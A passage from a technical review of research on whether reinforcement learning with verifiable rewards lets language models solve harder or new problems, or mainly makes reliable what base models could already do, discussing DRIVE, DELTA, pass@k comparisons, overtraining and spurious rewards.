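The medium-first schedule left out the easiest and hardest problems, which may explain its advantage better than the order does. Comparing the easy-first and hard-first schedules would be a fairer test of order because they have nearly the same mix of problems, but the group mainly compares hard-first with medium-first. The group also acknowledges that the medium-first schedule may be no better than training on medium problems alone.

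### DRIVE: a broad stage, then the hardest problems

*DRIVE* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Tencent, left the hardest problems for last. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on solutions from a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage used about 9,000 contest problems of mixed difficulty, with eight rollouts per problem. The second used the hardest problems from a set of 175 in LiveCodeBench V6, narrowing from 72 problems to 50 and then 25, with at least 64 rollouts per problem. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 15% chance of containing at least one correct program, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

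The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one attempt, averaged over repeated attempts. It leaves out LiveCodeBench V6 because the second stage of training used it.

| Training | LiveCodeBench V5 (167 problems) | LeetCode (32) | Codeforces (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.4 | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| Plus broad stage | 62.7 | 60.3 | 11.2 |
| Plus hard stage, without broad stage | 62.6 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
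| Plus both stages | 69.7 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| Plus both stages, with 109 more hard problems | 70.7 | 67.8 | 18.8 |
| Broad set alone, with longer answers allowed | 68.8 | 59.2 | 10.2 |

On LiveCodeBench, training on the broad set alone worked almost as well as the full recipe once the model could write longer answers. On Codeforces, the hardest of the three tests, it didn't improve the score. The hard stage alone raised the Codeforces score by 2.7 points, and the two stages together raised it by 6.7. The pattern was similar for a larger Tencent model, whose Codeforces score fell from 15.5% to 12.3% after the broad stage and rose to 19.4% after the hard one.

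The Codeforces test has only 33 problems, so the 6.7-point gain amounts to about two more problems solved per attempt at the whole set. Elicitation could explain the gain, because the fine-tuned model already solved 24.2% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, more than the final model solved in one. A rise in single-attempt accuracy is also weak evidence about coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that coverage on contest problems moved in opposite directions after training on mathematics alone and after training on mathematics plus code.

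Zhu and colleagues conclude that hard problems provide a useful signal and that easy ones dilute it. They cite a run in which training the fine-tuned model on all 175 LiveCodeBench V6 problems lowered its LeetCode score from 57.8% to 29.6%. That run also used the first stage's settings, including a shorter answer limit, so the drop cannot be attributed to the easy problems alone. Isolating the effect of difficulty would require a second stage on randomly chosen problems, with the same answer limit and the same number of rollouts and updates.

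A smaller experiment in *DRIVE* shows that initial success rate does not fully predict learning. The experiment trained a model on four problems for 60 steps. Success rates on two of them rose from 15.6% and 22% to about 80%. Another rose from 12% to 36.7%, and the fourth stayed at 12.5%. All four started with enough successes to give GRPO a signal, so something else about the problems must have affected how much the model improved. The problem that reached 36.7% improved more slowly when the model trained on it alone, which suggests some transfer from the others.

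Ficek and colleagues gained less from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised their 30B model's score on IOI 2025 from 21.7% to 46.7%. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward then added 1.8 points on IOI 2025, 3.7 on ICPC 2025 and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench Pro. They suggest that GRPO could learn only from problems near the limit of the model's ability, and that one reward at the end of as many as 255,000 tokens gives little guidance about which steps were useful. A larger system from the same group scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27.

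### Program families the model never solves

DELTA, a 2025 benchmark of synthetic programming problems, tests what happens when the base model fails all of many attempts at a problem, so an all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO no signal.

One set of problems comes from Manufactoria, a computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model writes a small program in a language made for the benchmark. The program reads colours from the front of the tape and can add colours to the end. In the HAS family of problems, it must accept any tape that contains a given sequence anywhere, such as blue, red, red, red.

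The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 742 HAS problems in two stages. They used the share of tests passed as the reward during a warm-up, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Success stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly to near 100%, much like the plateaus and jumps in the theory of mixed difficulty. The same pattern appeared with a 14B model and with other families of problems.

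One failed solution suggests why partial credit helped. It checks for the sequence only at the start of the tape and rejects the robot at the first mismatched colour. This gives the right verdict on many tapes, including all those that lack the sequence. After training, the model wrote a program that goes back and keeps looking after a mismatch. The two designs are similar, so rewarding the better failures could plausibly lead the model from the first to the second.

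Partial credit did not always work. On a harder problem family called PREPEND, where the program must put colours at the front of the tape, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

The researchers also tried replacing the warm-up with a curriculum of other problems. The model first practised on basic families and then on one of two intermediate families before it moved to HAS:

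- REGEX problems ask whether the tape matches a pattern. After this practice, the model learned to solve almost all the HAS problems.
- COMPR problems treat the colours as binary digits and ask whether the resulting number is large enough. After this practice, success on HAS stayed low.

Because both families were about equally difficult, the deciding factor was how closely the intermediate problems resembled the target. Partial credit was therefore only one way to make HAS learnable. Its advantage was that the researchers did not have to find a suitable family of related problems first.

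The rise from no successes to near-perfect accuracy is good evidence of a new ability. But the language was new to the model, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to write valid programs in it. The warm-up result also isn't easy-to-hard transfer, because the model trained on the same family of problems it eventually learned to solve.

### Harder, combined and new kinds of motion

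DELTA tests transfer on another set of problems, in which objects bounce inside polygons. The model writes a program that calculates where each object will be at a given time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems, 1,000 from each of six families. Each family adds one complication, such as a rotating container, a moving container, gravity or several objects.

The base model already solved some basic problems, so the researchers trained it with the all-or-nothing reward from the start. After about 200 of the 300 updates, the success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. The table shows how the trained model did on new problems.

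| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, same families | 70% to 85% |
| Easy | 50% to 75% |
| Medium | 15% to 50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Two complications combined, basic level | 60% to 70% |
| New dynamics, such as perfectly periodic motion | Near 0% |

Before training, the model rarely solved any of the easy, medium or hard problems, so training on basic problems did transfer to harder ones, but the gain shrank quickly as difficulty rose. In the gravity family, for example, a basic problem has a container with three or four sides and a slow object, while a hard one has seven or eight sides, an object moving several times as fast and gravity pulling at an angle. Faster objects bounce more often before the requested time, so small errors in handling collisions are more likely to make the answer wrong. A correct general simulator would work at every speed, which suggests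 that many of the programs handled only the simpler cases reliably.

The most impressive result was on problems that combined skills the model had practised only separately, such as moving containers and gravity. The model solved almost none of these problems before training and 60% to 70% afterwards. The researchers contrast this with OMEGA, a mathematical version of the three tests, on which models combined skills poorly. They argue that combining skills is easier in programming because a program can join separate pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new strategy.

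The model may still need little more than reliable basic skills to achieve this result. If it handles each of two complications correctly 70% to 85% of the time and errors are independent, it should solve 49% to 72% of the problems that combine them, and the observed success rate falls within that range. The base model was also unreliable on single complications, so its near-zero score on combinations doesn't show that combining them was the main obstacle.

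In the periodic problems, the container's rotation matches the object's speed so that the object bounces back and forth in a repeating pattern. The researchers attribute the near-zero scores to a need for new mathematical insight. But periodic motion follows the same collision rules as any other motion, so a fully correct simulator should handle it too. These tests also check positions over several cycles, so small errors can build up. The low scores may therefore reflect flaws in the programs as well as a limited ability to find new ideas.

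### Partial credit in contest programming

The warm-up that made HAS learnable has not brought similar gains on contest problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of LiveCodeBench and LeetCode problems and changed only the reward. As in DELTA, one version started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, in this case after 256 of 768 updates. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on new problems.

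| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Partial credit throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Partial credit, then all or nothing | 40.6% | 57.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning but made almost no difference to the final scores. With Qwen3-4B, it lowered pass@1 from 46.4% to 44.2%. The researchers also checked which of the 3,521 training problems the 7B model could solve at least once after training with each of the first two rewards. The outcome was the same for 97% of them. Of the remaining 97 problems, 52 were solved only with one reward and 45 only with the other. Partial credit therefore helped the model solve few problems that the ordinary reward had left unsolved.

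Li and colleagues trace this to the direction of the updates. In one problem, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. A crude program that worked with enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program used a better method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Partial credit reinforced the crude program and discouraged the one closer to a proper solution.

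The researchers examined 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed, and used another model to judge whether each program needed only small repairs or had taken a wrong approach. In 57% of the problems, partial credit reinforced at least one program with a wrong approach while discouraging one that needed only small repairs. On average, an update from such a group barely changed the probability of a known correct solution.

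The results may conflict because the HAS problems are more alike than contest problems. The HAS problems all need nearly the same program, so an improvement on one helps with the rest. Contest problems need many different algorithms, so a nearly correct solution to one may help little with the next. DELTA also points out that training on a large mixture returns to each hard problem too rarely for the model to get past a long plateau. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model saw each problem about 14 times.

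Training on contest problems can improve accuracy on other contest problems without giving partial credit. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on only 64 problems, with an average difficulty rating of 1706 on the scale that contest sites use. It then tested the model on two sets of 64 problems with higher average ratings. Accuracy rose from 24% to 34% on problems that needed similar algorithms (average rating 1905), and from 22% to 37% on recent problems chosen without regard to algorithm (average rating 2076).

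The larger gain on the less closely related problems suggests that the model became more reliable in general rather than mainly learning particular algorithms. The transfer also covered a smaller gap in difficulty than the ratings suggest. Before training, the model solved 26% of the 64 training problems, so the problems rated 370 points higher on average were only slightly harder for it.

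## Whether trained models solve anything the base model cannot

Most of the experiments on puzzles, mathematics and programming measured pass@1, which cannot distinguish eliciting an ability the base model already had from generalizing beyond it. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models over up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Their results are the strongest evidence that RLVR mainly elicits what the base model could already do.

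### Training on GSM8K and MATH, testing up to AIME

The main trained models in the comparison were SimpleRL-Zoo's versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues tested them on those two datasets and on harder ones, up to AIME 2024, so the comparison is an easy-to-hard test. If training on MATH produced a skill that extends to contest problems, the trained model should solve some AIME problems that the base model fails in every attempt.

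The trained models led at k = 1 on every test. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128, or roughly 24 of the 272 problems. Two other trained models, chosen because they do well on AIME, started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but also fell behind at large k.

The paper also lists which problems each 7B model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Zeng and colleagues had reported that RLVR raised their 7B model's average score on this test from 0.3% to 15.6%. Elicitation can explain this easy-to-hard transfer, because the base model could already occasionally solve every problem that the trained model solved.

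After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more problems also had a success rate of zero.

### Reasoning, perplexity, code and distillation

A base model could reach a high pass@k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To test for this, Yue and colleagues asked the 7B base model for AIME answers without reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right. On the 18 remaining problems, the pass@k curves looked much the same as before.

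They then read the solutions to the hardest of these problems, those a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven. Excluding one unclear case, five of the remaining six had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The trained model had solved six, and four had at least one such solution. In the same check on GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 rarely solved problems had at least one sound solution, as did 23 of the trained model's 25.

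The next check used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives each token. The researchers sampled 16 solutions per problem from each model on two AIME problems and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they resembled what the base model already tends to write.

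Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 1.4%, although the base model would almost never write the solution. Low perplexity therefore shows that the trained model's style is close to the base model's, but not that the base model would produce the decisive idea.

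Programming gives cleaner evidence because guessing hardly helps. Yue and colleagues compared a 7B model with a version trained on 12,000 programming problems, and a 14B model with its own trained version. The curves crossed as they had in mathematics. In a run of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems that the paper lists, the 7B model solved 23 before training and 20 after, losing four and gaining one.

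Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k, while an RLVR-trained version of the same base model did not, so the limit is not due to network size. But the distilled model learned from another model's solutions, and the RLVR model had only its own attempts. The contrast is therefore better evidence about where new solutions come from than about rewards as such.

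### How much of the loss comes from long training

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, and tracked coverage during training. The table shows the results, in percent, on 821 Omni-MATH problems not used in training and on MATH500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
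|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in pass@256. At 150 steps, coverage on MATH500 was slightly above the base model's. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms compared (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) also matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, scoring 69.2% to 69.7%. The paper's statement that base models consistently win at large k is therefore too strong for its shorter runs. But none of these runs raised coverage by much, and that matters most for elicitation.

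### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k gives base models credit for correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. The metric uses the pass@k formula with this stricter count of successes.

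One solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct illustrates the objection. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model sets up the right equation but gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when adding four numbers, and 805 instead of 905 when adding two others. The errors cancel when it subtracts, giving the right answer, 73. A strict grader would fail this solution, though a lenient one might say that the model used the right method.

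Wen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of solutions to grade, too many to do by hand, so they used an 8B reasoning model as the judge. It checked each solution several times, and they reported results under three rules: at least one check passes, most pass, or all pass. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained with DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which cannot be in the base model's training data because it is newer than that data.

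The new measure changed the results less on other tests. The trained model had a small advantage on MATH500 and on AMC23, an easier contest, and none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch with the training data, which had only whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics problems and answers in many forms. But varied answers are also harder to guess, so guessing should help the base model least on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues measured the 9-point lead. Flawed reasoning therefore explains part of the crossover on AIME but probably little of it on Minerva.

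The judge is another source of uncertainty because it grades reasoning for completeness as well as accuracy. It may fail a terse but sound solution from a base model and pass a fuller one from a trained model. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning, although its reward depends only on the answer. Their main assumption is that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning. If 90% of those attempts and 10% of the flawed ones get the right answer, the overall success rate is 18%. In a large group, the average advantage is then +1.87 for attempts with correct reasoning and −0.21 for flawed attempts, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

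The theorem concerns how common correct reasoning becomes, and it applies only if some attempts already reason correctly. If none do, the average advantage of the flawed attempts is zero, and training has no correct reasoning to reinforce. The theorem is therefore compatible with training eliciting correct reasoning that the base model can already produce. The gap on AIME is too, unless the base model's CoT-Pass@K stays at zero on particular problems that the trained model solves. In a rerun of the DAPO training, the share of right answers backed by correct reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising slowly, as it would if training were reinforcing existing good solutions.

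### Thirty problems, one temperature and one prompt

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fact that the 7B model lost four and gained none is weak evidence by itself. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all be losses one time in 16. But the same crossing appears on sets with hundreds of problems, in several model families, and in programming. The small size of AIME casts more doubt on any claim that a model has gained one or two problems there.

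Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, is another possible cause. RLVR makes a model's choices less varied at any given temperature, so when Yue and colleagues ran both models at 0.6, the base model's attempts differed more from one another. They then raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, measured by entropy. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the result.

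The prompt affects scores at small k more than at large k. Yue and colleagues gave base models the same prompt as the trained models, with no worked examples, and the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless answers. In the Omni-MATH experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH500 before training, while Zeng and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same base model. Differences in prompts, sampling and grading probably explain this gap, and they could account for much of what looks like a 40-point gain from RLVR. Even with the poor prompt, the base model solved 96.2% of the problems when given 256 attempts. A better prompt would strengthen the case for elicitation, because it would raise the base model's score and reduce the gain attributable to training.

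It is unclear whether this pattern holds at larger scale. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper: Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity* points out that the models people use often combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. A fair large-scale test would compare DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which differ only by reinforcement learning, rather than with DeepSeek-R1. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Yue and colleagues report the same pattern in a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a near-frontier model from mid-2025 whose reasoning training used only RLVR. They limit their conclusion to current RLVR, mostly in open-source work, and acknowledge "very few" problems that only the trained model solves. This single check is weak evidence about later models with much larger training runs, and some researchers argue that longer training, as in the ProRL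 project, does enable models to solve problems the base model cannot.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Total coverage can fall while a model learns to solve new problems, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues extended their training on hard problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026) tracked individual problems to separate the gains from the losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem, and tested it on harder problem sets with 256 attempts per problem.

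Chen and colleagues explain the losses using the formula for pass@k. If a problem has success rate p, a small rise in p increases pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that rise. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one eighth. More training on a problem that the model solves in one of eight rollouts can therefore make success more reliable, but it can hardly raise pass@256. It also concentrates the model on the approaches it already uses most, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. They call such updates overtraining.

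By this standard, most of an ordinary run is overtraining, and the proportion grows as the run continues. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The same thing happened in Yue and colleagues' longer Omni-MATH runs.

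To look for gains, the researchers took the 265 problems in AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. It had solved the other 711 at least once.

| | After epoch 2 | After epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Base-unsolved problems now solved (of 265) | 70 | 38 |
| Of those, solved at least twice | 27 | 17 |
| Of those, solved at least five times | 3 | 3 |

By epoch 20, the model had also lost the ability to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, for a net loss of 114. Of the 265 initially unsolved problems, 134 were solved by at least one of the six checkpoints examined.

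Chance alone would produce some of these gains. A problem with a true success rate of one in 256 goes unsolved through 256 attempts 37% of the time, and a second set of 256 attempts would then solve it 63% of the time with no training in between. Chen and colleagues calculate how surprising a gain is if the success rate has not changed. When c successes occur in two sets of 256 attempts, the probability that all of them fall in the second set is

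C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one success, about 25% for two and 3.1% for five. Most of the gains are therefore weak evidence, since only three problems at epoch 20 reached five successes, and a few such jumps can happen by luck among hundreds of problems. The losses are stronger evidence. If training had changed no success rates, chance would move about as many problems out of coverage as into it, but 152 were lost and only 38 gained. Of the lost problems, 32 had at least five successes under the base model.

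The researchers also point out that 68 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints. This makes it less likely that those gains came from one lucky checkpoint, but all the comparisons share one set of base-model attempts. If the base model failed a problem in that set by chance, every later checkpoint that solved it would appear to show a gain. A second set of 256 attempts by the base model on the same 265 problems would show how many gains to expect from chance.

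### Training only on problems with no success

Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems that the model solved a chosen number of times in eight rollouts. When they updated only on problems it failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard test sets. Updating on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

GRPO cannot learn from a group with no successes, but the experiment used a different rule that gave each wrong attempt −1 without comparing it to the rest of its group. Every update therefore made the sampled wrong attempts less likely and shifted probability to other attempts, some of which may be correct.

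None of these updates reinforced a correct solution, so the model cannot have learned to solve the problems by repeating solutions it found in training. A simpler explanation is that the updates made common mistakes less likely and rarer approaches more likely. The base model could probably already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of failing eight times in a row. The result shows that RLVR need not reduce coverage, but it is less clear that the model acquired a skill it lacked.

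The group built a practical method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), on the same idea. It weights each problem by how much a higher success rate is expected to raise pass@16, given the successes so far. It gives about two thirds of the weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts, and none to problems with four or more. It also gives correct attempts less weight than wrong ones. The table compares its pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a plain method that rewards correct attempts and penalizes wrong ones on all problems.

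| Test | Base model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG also kept most of the usual gain in pass@1, which rose from 28.5% to 37.1% on OlympiadBench and from 24.4% to 37.1% on Minerva. Its coverage was almost exactly the same as the base model's on three of the four tests. Coverage rose 10 points on the fourth, AIME, but that amounts to three problems, and each method was trained only once. BBG is good evidence that the curves don't have to cross. It adds little evidence that training creates new abilities, because a model that keeps all its old coverage and becomes more reliable fits well with the view that training elicits abilities the base model already has.

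Stopping training early had some of the same effect. With a related method, ending the run at epoch 5 instead of epoch 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 by about three points.

### Why "cannot solve" needs a budget

A language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so any finite text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem, has some chance of appearing. With unlimited attempts, the base model could therefore solve nearly everything, and no training method could add to what it can solve. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is well within practical limits.

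Whether a model can solve a problem depends partly on how researchers sample from it. Both Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. If every correct solution needs a discarded token, the model will never solve the problem, however many attempts it gets. A small change in one token's probability could then make the problem solvable.

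Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within stated limits on sampling, search and training. They define elicitation as making behaviours in that set more reliable, and creation as adding behaviours to it. Creation is close to what generalization means here.

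They derive the distinction from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model has

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Li and Liu call this a free-energy view because physicists use the same expression for systems that balance energy against disorder. With a reward of 0 or 1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This raises a success rate of 0.1% to 96%, but a rate of one in a billion to only 0.002%, and a rate of zero stays at zero. A large rise in pass@1 can therefore come entirely from reweighting answers the base model could already produce.

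Li and Liu use this to describe four situations:

- The base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and training stabilizes it.
- The behaviour is rare but appears in enough attempts, and training amplifies it. This is the case that people most easily mistake for creation.
- The behaviour lies behind a barrier, a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes. Reaching it takes something that changes how the model generates attempts, such as search, tools or rewards for partial progress.
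- The base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so it needs new information, for example from a teacher.

The formula has limited relevance to the experiments above, because many RLVR runs set the penalty to zero. As β approaches zero, the best possible model solves every problem whose starting success rate is above zero. The number of rollouts then limits the run, since training can only reinforce correct attempts that are sampled. The paper also contains no experiments and offers no single way to measure accessible support. For example, a long solution that the base model completes once in 70,000 attempts is rare but reachable with a budget of a million attempts, and behind a barrier with a budget of 256.

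The definitions still clarify the argument about distillation. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create a capability because the solutions carry new information. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best attempts would mostly elicit capabilities it already has. Li and Liu also accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but they credit the search or interaction that exposes new solutions, not the reward alone. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar middle position, in which RLVR mostly sharpens what the base model can do but may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. This position rests partly on experiments with controlled pretraining.

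### Attempts and rounds: a search agent

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents, models that act in several rounds and see the result of each action, under a stated budget. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds. The limit on rounds matters because some tasks need information from one round to choose the next action. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who the director is, so even a thousand attempts with one search each may not help.

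Their formal definition of the capability boundary lets k go to infinity, which again makes almost every problem solvable. In their experiments, they used a more useful definition that counts a problem as within the boundary if the agent solves it at least once in 64 attempts of up to five rounds. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it on 200 questions that each require two facts. Half are comparison questions, where the agent can look up the facts independently, and half are bridge questions, where the second search depends on the first. They trained one version with GRPO and another with supervised fine-tuning on expert searches for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 new problems each version solved at least once.

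| Test problems | Base model | GRPO | Gained and lost by GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 and 3 | 89 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 and 1 | 85 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 and 1 | 73 |

On bridge questions, the curves crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues. With one attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, 36.3% to 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the GRPO-trained model led by four problems. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks that require a chain of searches.

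Four problems are not enough to establish that the trained model solves anything the base model cannot. Although the training contained no mathematics, the trained model solved three MATH500 problems that the base model did not and failed three that the base model solved, which suggests roughly how many results change by chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains 11% of the time. An earlier checkpoint, 150 steps before the end, solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning is stronger, since nine bridge questions were solved only by the GRPO version and one only by the fine-tuned version.

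The group's own analysis also suggests elicitation. On the five gained bridge questions, the base model had often found the right first paragraph but failed to use it for the second search. The base model gave high probability to the GRPO version's searches, and Zhai and colleagues describe training as reweighting existing strategies while adding very few new ones. Under Li and Liu's definitions, this is elicitation if the base model could have solved the same questions with somewhat more attempts. Running the base model 1,000 times on those five questions would help settle this.

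The results also show that a budget can change an agent's behaviour as well as limit it. Zhai and colleagues prove that allowing more rounds never lowers the score, assuming the agent ignores rounds it does not need. But the base model's single-attempt accuracy on comparison questions fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five, a drop far too large to be chance. A tighter limit may make the agent answer sooner. A fair test of whether training added an ability must therefore give both models the same number of attempts and rounds, and check whether the base model would have done better under a different limit.

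## Gains from random rewards, single examples and leaked test questions

Scores on hard mathematics tests can rise substantially after training that contains almost no mathematical information. Researchers have produced large gains either by assigning rewards at random or by repeating a single problem thousands of times. When a model's AIME score rises after training on easy problems, the problems themselves may therefore have contributed little to the gain. The effect is best documented in Qwen models, which many experiments on easy-to-hard transfer use.

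### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a large collection of contest problems, and changed only the reward rule. For the wrong-answer rule, they chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Attempts that earn the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
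|---|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Those with a common wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A random half | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Those with any answer in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards on MATH500, where the model scored 49.4% before reinforcement learning, and about two thirds on AIME 2024. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model's training data. The weaker rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

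The result mostly did not hold outside the Qwen family. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random or wrong rewards either helped Llama models little or made them worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the model's gain came from problems on which it switched from plain language to code.

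The group tested whether code caused the improvement by making models begin every answer with a sentence promising to use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also tried withholding the reward from any answer containing code. The box reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still worked as well as before on MATH500, so code explains only part of the effect. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also discourages other unhelpful behavior, such as repeating text.

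The starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat showing the original model a few worked examples, which requires no training.

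### How random rewards can have an effect

A random reward is as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it, so the changes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping, which limits how far a round of GRPO updates can move each probability. When a token's probability rises above the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases but allows decreases. When it falls below the lower limit, clipping does the reverse.

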